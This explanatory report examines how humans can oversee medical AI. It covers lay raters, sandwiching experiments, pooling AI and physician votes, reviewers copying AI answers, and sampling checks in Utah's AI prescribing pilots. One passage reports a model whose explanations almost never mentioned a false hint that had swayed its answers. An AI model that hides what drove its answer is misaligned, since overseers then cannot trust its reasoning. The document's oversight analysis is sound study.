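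In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, participants were satisfied with 85.0% of replies drafted by AI and 75.6% of those written by people, and they preferred the AI drafts however serious the topic was. A meta-analysis, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, found that AI replies scored about one standard deviation higher than physicians' replies for empathy. These preferences don't show that the AI replies were unsafe. They are still a practical concern, because the review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* reports that higher empathy ratings sometimes went with less agreement with the scientific consensus and more potential for harm.

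Lay people may also prefer AI replies because they show effort that busy clinicians don't have time for. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, had 30 lay people rate their satisfaction with replies to real patients' messages. AI replies averaged 3.96 out of 5 and clinicians' replies 3.05, but the AI replies were almost six times as long. Lay people were more satisfied with clinicians' replies when they were longer, but the length of AI replies made no clear difference. A very short reply can leave a patient's question unanswered, so some of this preference is reasonable.

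### What patients can contribute

Even an accurate answer is of little use to patients who can't follow it, and doctors are poorly placed to judge whether an answer is clear because they already know the subject. Participants in Shekar and colleagues' experiment found the doctors' answers harder to understand than the AI's. One doctor's advice on taping fingers for sport contained so many typing errors that a reader could easily have lost track of the method.

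Patients also know their own goals and what they can manage. A doctor can check that a diet suits someone with diabetes, but the patient knows whether they can afford the food and whether their family will eat it. The patients Chen and colleagues surveyed rated AI 9.1 out of 10 for convenience, but only 5.1 for psychological support and 5.6 for personalising advice. The physicians independently complained that the AI's emotional support was formulaic and its advice too general, so patients had noticed some of the same faults without medical training.

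Patients don't always prefer a chatbot. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages*, a panel of patients rated replies to messages from people with cancer. For general education, they found the chatbot about as complete and trustworthy as physicians. For decisions about treatment, they gave one of the two lowest trust ratings to 49% of the chatbot's replies and 7% of the physicians'. They also rated the chatbot's replies much less complete. Patients can evidently notice some inadequate answers, but these ratings don't show whether they could notice that a specific warning was missing.

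Patients can help write answers as well as rate them. Patients and doctors jointly wrote the answers to 20 questions in the bowel disease handbook, and GPT-3.5 did significantly worse than the handbook on these questions. Most of the answers patients contributed were about psychological problems, where experience of living with the disease is especially relevant.

How much risk to accept, for example when deciding whether to remove a suspicious mole, is partly a question of values. An AI that advises millions of people needs a default policy on when to send someone to hospital, and the public has a legitimate say in that policy because they bear the consequences.

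Ratings of finished answers are a poor way to find out what risks people accept. Someone who prefers an answer without an ambulance warning may have accepted the risk or may not know about it. A developer should first tell people how likely the emergency is and what could happen, as researchers do in choice experiments on screening, and then ask when they would want the AI to tell them to go to hospital.

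### Can AI help lay people reach experts' verdicts?

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, proposed a way to test whether people can supervise an AI that knows more than they do. The method is called sandwiching because the AI's ability lies between that of nonexperts and experts. Nonexperts try to get reliable answers from the AI, or train it to give them, without help from experts. Experts then check the results. If nonexperts can match experts in this way, similar methods might later work for AI systems that know more than any expert.

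Samuel Bowman and colleagues ran an early version in 2022, using exam questions and questions about long texts that people had little time to read. People who could talk to an unreliable AI model answered more accurately than the model alone or people without it. The questions had known answers, which took the place of the experts' verdicts.

A large medical trial had a much less encouraging result. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios about someone falling ill. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had set the correct answers. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home,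 such as a search engine.

| | AI models alone | People using the AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People in the control group were more likely than those using AI to name a relevant condition, and about as likely to choose the right action.

The conversations show two reasons for the poor results. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message lacked important information. Participants also had trouble recognising good suggestions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but participants often left it out of their final answer. Of the conditions the models suggested, 34.0% were correct, compared with 38.7% of those the participants listed, so participants did only slightly better than picking from the suggestions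 at random.

Bean and colleagues tested medical assistance, so their trial is only indirect evidence about sandwiching. Someone rating an AI's answer could avoid incomplete descriptions by pasting the whole question and answer into a second AI, but they would still have difficulty recognising good suggestions. The three models they tested are also much weaker than today's, though better models won't necessarily help if people still can't tell which suggestions to accept.

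Lay raters could also lead the AI towards their own mistakes. Some participants in the trial asked questions such as "Could this be related to stress?" Afolabi and colleagues found that when they added a false hint to medical exam questions, ChatGPT-5's accuracy fell from 91% to 26%, and its explanations almost never mentioned the hint. These hints stated outright that a wrong answer was correct, so a tentative question might have less effect. Still, a developer should have the AI assess an answer before the lay rater gives an opinion.

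In a better test for AI oversight, lay raters would judge a mix of complete medical answers and answers from which doctors had removed a vital warning. Some raters would work alone and others with an AI's help, and the AI would also judge the answers by itself, to show whether the people added anything. Researchers could measure how many missing warnings each group found and how many complete answers it wrongly rejected. Because the researchers would know which warnings were missing, they could score the results even where doctors disagree about an answer's overall quality.

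## Pools that include the AI, and doctors who see its answer

People who consult an AI before judging a case may repeat its mistakes, so their opinions are no longer an independent check on it. But if software combines the AI's answer with answers that doctors gave before seeing it, the AI contributes to the verdict as one more member of the pool, without influencing the others.

### Adding the AI's vote to the doctors' votes

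Two studies from 2020 showed that pooling AI and doctors' judgments can work even with AI systems that are now outdated. *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms* (Schaffter, Buist and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition in which 126 teams built programs to find breast cancer. The researchers merged the eight best programs, then added the radiologist's recall decision from the original screening. They set each AI version to find the same share of cancers as the radiologist (85.9% in US data, 77.1% in Swedish data) and compared how many healthy women it cleared.

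| | Healthy women cleared, US | Healthy women cleared, Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Best single program | 66.3% | 88% |
| Eight programs merged | 76.1% | 92.5% |
| One radiologist | 90.5% | 96.7% |
| Eight programs and one radiologist | 92.0% | 98.5% |

The merged programs were worse than a radiologist, but adding them to the radiologist's decision still reduced false alarms. Among 10,000 healthy women, false alarms would fall from 950 to 800 at the US rates and from 330 to 150 at the Swedish rates.

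Adding the AI did not improve the joint decisions of two Swedish radiologists, who found 83.9% of cancers and cleared 98.5% of healthy women. Schaffter and colleagues had tuned their formula on the decisions of single radiologists, so it probably gave too little weight to the more reliable joint decisions. A developer who changes the human members of a pool should therefore re-estimate the weights.

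*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) found a similar benefit on 600 images of skin lesions with seven possible diagnoses. Individuals were right 64.8% of the time, groups 73.7%, and the AI 76.9%. Combining a group's votes with the AI's probabilities raised accuracy to 81.0%, even though groups alone were less accurate than the AI.

### Doctors and language models

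In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to diagnoses with many possible answers. They took 40,762 lists of diagnoses that physicians had given for 2,133 written cases on the Human Diagnosis Project platform, and had five language models diagnose the same cases. Software combined the lists by rank, as in the earlier studies of that platform, but also gave more weight to more accurate sources. Each model had its own weight, but all the physicians shared one because many had diagnosed only a few cases.

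Pools that combined physicians and models did better than pools of only physicians or only models. Adding a single physician improved every model, even though four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician. Even the weakest model, which was less accurate than the average physician, usually helped physicians slightly. A group of physicians gained more from adding one of the two best models than from adding another physician.

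The next table shows how often one side listed a correct diagnosis that the other had missed. The ranges cover the five models.

| Who missed the correct diagnosis | Share of all cases | Who listed it, as a share of those cases |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 34–54% | One physician: 30–38%; five physicians pooled: 55–65% |
| One physician | 49% | One model: 31–51% |
| Five physicians pooled | 22% | One model: 17–32% |

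The same cases tended to be hard for physicians and models. A physician listed the correct diagnosis in 51% of all cases, but in only 30% to 38% of the cases that a model missed. Even so, in at least 10% of all cases, a physician listed the correct diagnosis and the model did not.

When two models were both wrong, they were also more likely to put the same wrong diagnosis first than a physician and a model who were both wrong. Correct diagnoses therefore got points from both physicians and models, while many wrong ones got points from only one group. Five models probably provide less independent information than their number suggests, perhaps because they learned from much of the same text.

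Zöller and colleagues suggest using this difference more cheaply by consulting a second physician only when the first disagrees with the models or is unsure. This would miss mistakes that the physician and the models share, but those should be rarer than mistakes shared by two models, as long as the physician answers first.

Pooling also worked with medical students. Groups of students and models outperformed both individual physicians and groups of physicians, though the models alone already outperformed most physicians. The researchers treat the gains they measured as an upper limit for practice, because the platform's hand-picked cases may not be typical of those in a clinic. The models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are far weaker than today's.

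### How a weaker member can correct a stronger one

Suppose an AI is more accurate than a dermatologist, and both say only "melanoma" or "mole". When they disagree, the AI is right more often on average, so the most accurate way to pool their answers is usually to follow the AI. The dermatologist's opinion becomes more useful if the AI gives a probability, because that opinion can then count for more when the AI is uncertain.

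For example, suppose a dermatologist finds 80% of melanomas and wrongly flags 20% of moles. A "melanoma" vote from this dermatologist multiplies the odds of melanoma by four. If the AI put the chance of melanoma at 40%, the vote raises it to 73%. If the AI put it at 5%, the vote raises it only to 17%, so "mole" remains the more likely diagnosis. The calculation assumes that the AI's probabilities are well calibrated and that the AI and the dermatologist make errors independently.

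Ranked lists work similarly. A physician's first choice can raise a diagnosis that the model ranked third, but is less likely to displace one that several accurate models all ranked first.

### Better models leave fewer mistakes to correct

Experienced dermatologists were slightly more accurate than AI in a June 2026 comparison reported by HealthDay. Julien Anriot and colleagues used 1,117 cases with nine possible categories of diagnosis. Experts with more than ten years' experience were right 74.2% of the time, compared with 72.2% for the best AI, an image-only version of a model called PanDerm. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), the cases deliberately included rare and atypical tumours, and doctors with less than a year's experience were right 59.1% of the time. The multimodal version of PanDerm scored lower than the image-only one despite having more input, at 66.3% (Cancer.fr,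 2026).

When the task was only to judge whether a lesion was malignant, the AI model PanDerm cleared 94% of benign lesions and physicians cleared 65%, but expert dermatologists found the largest share of malignant ones (The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*). PanDerm's balanced accuracy was 82%, which implies that it missed about 30% of malignant lesions. An expert's time would therefore be better spent on lesions that such an AI clears than on those it flags.

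The gap between AI and generalists is much wider in written cases. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents a study, published in Science in October 2026, of the MAI-DxO system. The system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, while physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more ordinary emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

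MAI-DxO missed only 17% of the difficult cases, which leaves a generalist few mistakes to correct. If physicians solved 36% of those missed cases, as they did overall, they would be right where the system was wrong in about 6% of all cases. The true share is probably lower, because physicians in the study by Zöller and colleagues did worse than usual on cases that a model had missed. A pool would also need a way to pick out the physicians' correct answers from their many disagreements with the AI.

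Specialists might correct more of the mistakes. According to IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, specialists or teams usually handle such difficult cases, but the comparison did not include them. EconoTimes notes that the study also "did not establish patient outcomes". Microsoft plans to test the system in a hospital.

MAI-DxO is a kind of pool in which one language model plays five doctors, including a challenger who looks for evidence against the group's favoured diagnosis. 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), another Chinese report, describes a patient with weak legs, repeated falls and bleeding gums. GPT-5 working alone concentrated on nerve disease. MAI-DxO connected the bleeding gums with the patient's stomach surgery and lack of fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

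Assigning roles to a model can make it reconsider, but cannot add medical knowledge the model lacks. An overseer should not count the five simulated doctors as five independent votes.

### Doctors who see the AI's answer

In the studies of pooled votes, doctors judged the cases without seeing the AI's answer, but in a clinic they would usually see it. Tschandl and colleagues also tested the effect of seeing it, with 302 people from 41 countries, most of them dermatologists. Each person diagnosed skin images alone, then saw one of several kinds of computer advice and could change the diagnosis.

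Showing people the AI's probability for each of the seven diagnoses raised their accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%. Showing them only the probability that the lesion was malignant did not help them choose among the seven, and neither did showing them similar images with known diagnoses.

This gain brought people up to about the AI's level. The tests contained equal numbers of all seven diagnoses, and the AI's average accuracy across the seven was 77.7%. Similarly, in *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, the paper that introduced PanDerm, 41 clinicians improved from 69% to 80% with the AI's advice, while the AI alone scored 81%.

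*Man, Machine, or Both?*, a 2026 commentary, cites Tschandl and colleagues as evidence that people and AI together outperform either alone. This holds for the study's pooled votes, which beat the AI by four percentage points, but not clearly for individuals who saw the AI's answer and then decided for themselves. Those individuals may have abandoned some correct diagnoses when the AI contradicted them. Pooling the votes they cast before seeing its answer would have preserved those diagnoses.

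Less experienced doctors still gain a lot from AI advice. The review *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?* reports that AI help raised generalists' sensitivity from 64.6% to 92.5% and lowered their specificity by 6.3 percentage points. Among 1,000 patients, 60 of them with cancer, generalists using AI would find about 17 more cancers and raise about 59 more false alarms. Expert dermatologists' sensitivity rose only from 84.2% to 86.3%.

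### What happens when the advice is wrong

Tschandl and colleagues altered some of the AI's answers to see how people respond to a faulty AI. Where the AI had favoured the correct diagnosis, they switched the probabilities so that it favoured a random wrong one. The 155 people in this experiment did not know which answers were false.

The median person's accuracy rose by 9.5 percentage points with the AI's genuine answers and fell by 6.3 points with the false ones. If about 64% of people's first diagnoses were right, as in the main experiment, a typical person gave up roughly one in ten of their correct diagnoses after seeing false answers. Because the false answers were random, some must have looked implausible. Doctors might follow an AI's real mistakes more often, since a melanoma that the AI misclassifies as a mole may look like a mole to them too.

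The evidence is mixed on whether novices follow bad advice more than experts do. In the main experiment, the least experienced people changed 26.0% of their diagnoses after seeing the AI's answer, compared with 14.7% for experts. Novices had more mistakes to correct, so much of that difference may have been sensible. But novices tended to accept advice even when it contradicted a diagnosis they were confident about. When the AI contradicted them, experts switched 29.8% of the time if they were confident and 53.9% if they were not. The experiment used answer speed as a rough measure of confidence.

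False answers lowered accuracy at every level of experience. Only 14 people in that part of the study had more than ten years' experience, so it can't show precisely how well experience protects against bad advice. People also switched to the AI's answer more often when the AI gave it a much higher probability than theirs, so wrong answers do the most damage when the AI is confident in them.

Some AI mistakes will affect particular groups of patients. *Man, Machine, or Both?* notes that public skin-image datasets contain too few images of darker skin, and that diagnostic accuracy is lower for people with darker skin. If several doctors rely on a model with this weakness, they could all miss a melanoma that each might have recognised without the model.

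### How five reviewers become fewer than three

Suppose an AI and five reviewers are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and they would all make their errors independently. Now let each reviewer copy the AI's answer on a random share *a* of cases and judge the rest alone. Two reviewers both copy the AI on a share *a*² of cases, so their errors have a correlation of *a*². The formula for equivalent independent experts then gives

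equivalent number of reviewers = 5/(1 + 4*a*²)

If each reviewer copies the AI half the time, this comes to 2.5. The table also shows how often a majority of the five would be right.

| Share of cases on which each reviewer copies the AI | Equivalent reviewers | Majority right, all cases | Majority right when the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| 25% | 4.0 | 91.5% | 68.3% |
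| 50% | 2.5 | 85.7% | 31.7% |
| 75% | 1.5 | 81.1% | 5.8% |

Each reviewer is still right 80% of the time in every row, so testing reviewers individually would not reveal the problem. Yet when they copy the AI half the time, the panel catches fewer than a third of the AI's errors. Three independent reviewers would do better than these five, because together they would be right 89.6% of the time.

Copying looks more attractive when the AI is better than the reviewers. If the AI is right 95% of the time and five reviewers each copy it on half the cases, their majority vote is right 95.8% of the time, compared with 94.2% if they never look at its answer. But they catch only 31.7% of the AI's errors. If the reviewers judge alone and a weighted vote then combines their five answers with the AI's, the result is right 98.0% of the time. In the weighted vote, the AI's answer stands unless at least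 four of the five reviewers disagree with it.

A developer can keep reviewers' votes independent, and still let reviewers benefit from the AI's advice, by recording their judgments before showing them its answer. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with US physicians, used this order in one group. Physicians in that group gave their own diagnosis first. A customised version of GPT-4 then gave its diagnosis, listed where the two agreed and disagreed, criticised both and invited discussion.

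### Checking an AI that prescribes acne treatments

A Utah pilot with real patients now includes doctors' review of AI decisions. In October 2026 the state let Nolla Health use AI to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the AI's decisions after they are made, and after that checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

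The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes some state rules for 12 months and states that this is not an endorsement of the AI. Patients who are physically harmed keep their legal remedies under laws the agreement does not waive.

Suppose the AI makes a serious error in one case in 1,000. If a physician checks *n* randomly chosen cases and recognises every error, then

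chance of finding at least one error = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

The chance of such an error occurring is 9.5% in the first 100 patients and 39.4% in the first 500, so the pilot would probably reach its final stage without anyone seeing the error. Even if the physician finds no errors in 500 cases, the true rate could plausibly be as high as six in 1,000.

The chance of finding the error in the final stage depends on the size of the weekly sample. The next table shows this chance for three hypothetical sample sizes. In the last column, the physician is assumed to recognise only half of the errors, perhaps because the AI's prescription influences their judgment.

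| Cases checked each week | Found in one week | Found within a year | Found within a year if the physician recognises half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0% | 64.7% | 40.6% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 92.6% | 72.8% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 99.4% | 92.6% |

It would take about 3,000 checks to have a 95% chance of finding the error at least once, or nearly three years at 20 checks a week. The final stage will also last less than a year unless the state extends the agreement, because the first 500 patients take up part of the 12 months.

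If the AI treats 1,000 patients a week and a physician checks 50 of them, about 20 errors will occur for each one that appears in the sample, and finding that one does not prevent the others. Checking a sample afterward is therefore a reasonable way to look for common problems, but it does little to protect individual patients from a rare one. Restricting the AI to a short list of skin treatments probably protects them better, because it limits the harm a wrong prescription can do.

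An earlier Utah pilot, in which the company Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, requires more checks at the start. *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, reports that physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. An error that occurs in one in 1,000 cases would have a 71.4% chance of appearing at least once in those 1,250. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI generally agreed with physicians in the first five months. The company's own physicians supplied those data, though the state has started an independent review.

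Nolla's reviewers could find more errors with the same number of checks by looking first at patients whose skin got worse and at cases where a second AI model disagreed with the prescription. They would still need a random sample, because both models might make the same mistake and some patients might never report a problem. For part of that sample, the physician could choose a treatment based on the patient's photographs and answers before seeing the AI's prescription.
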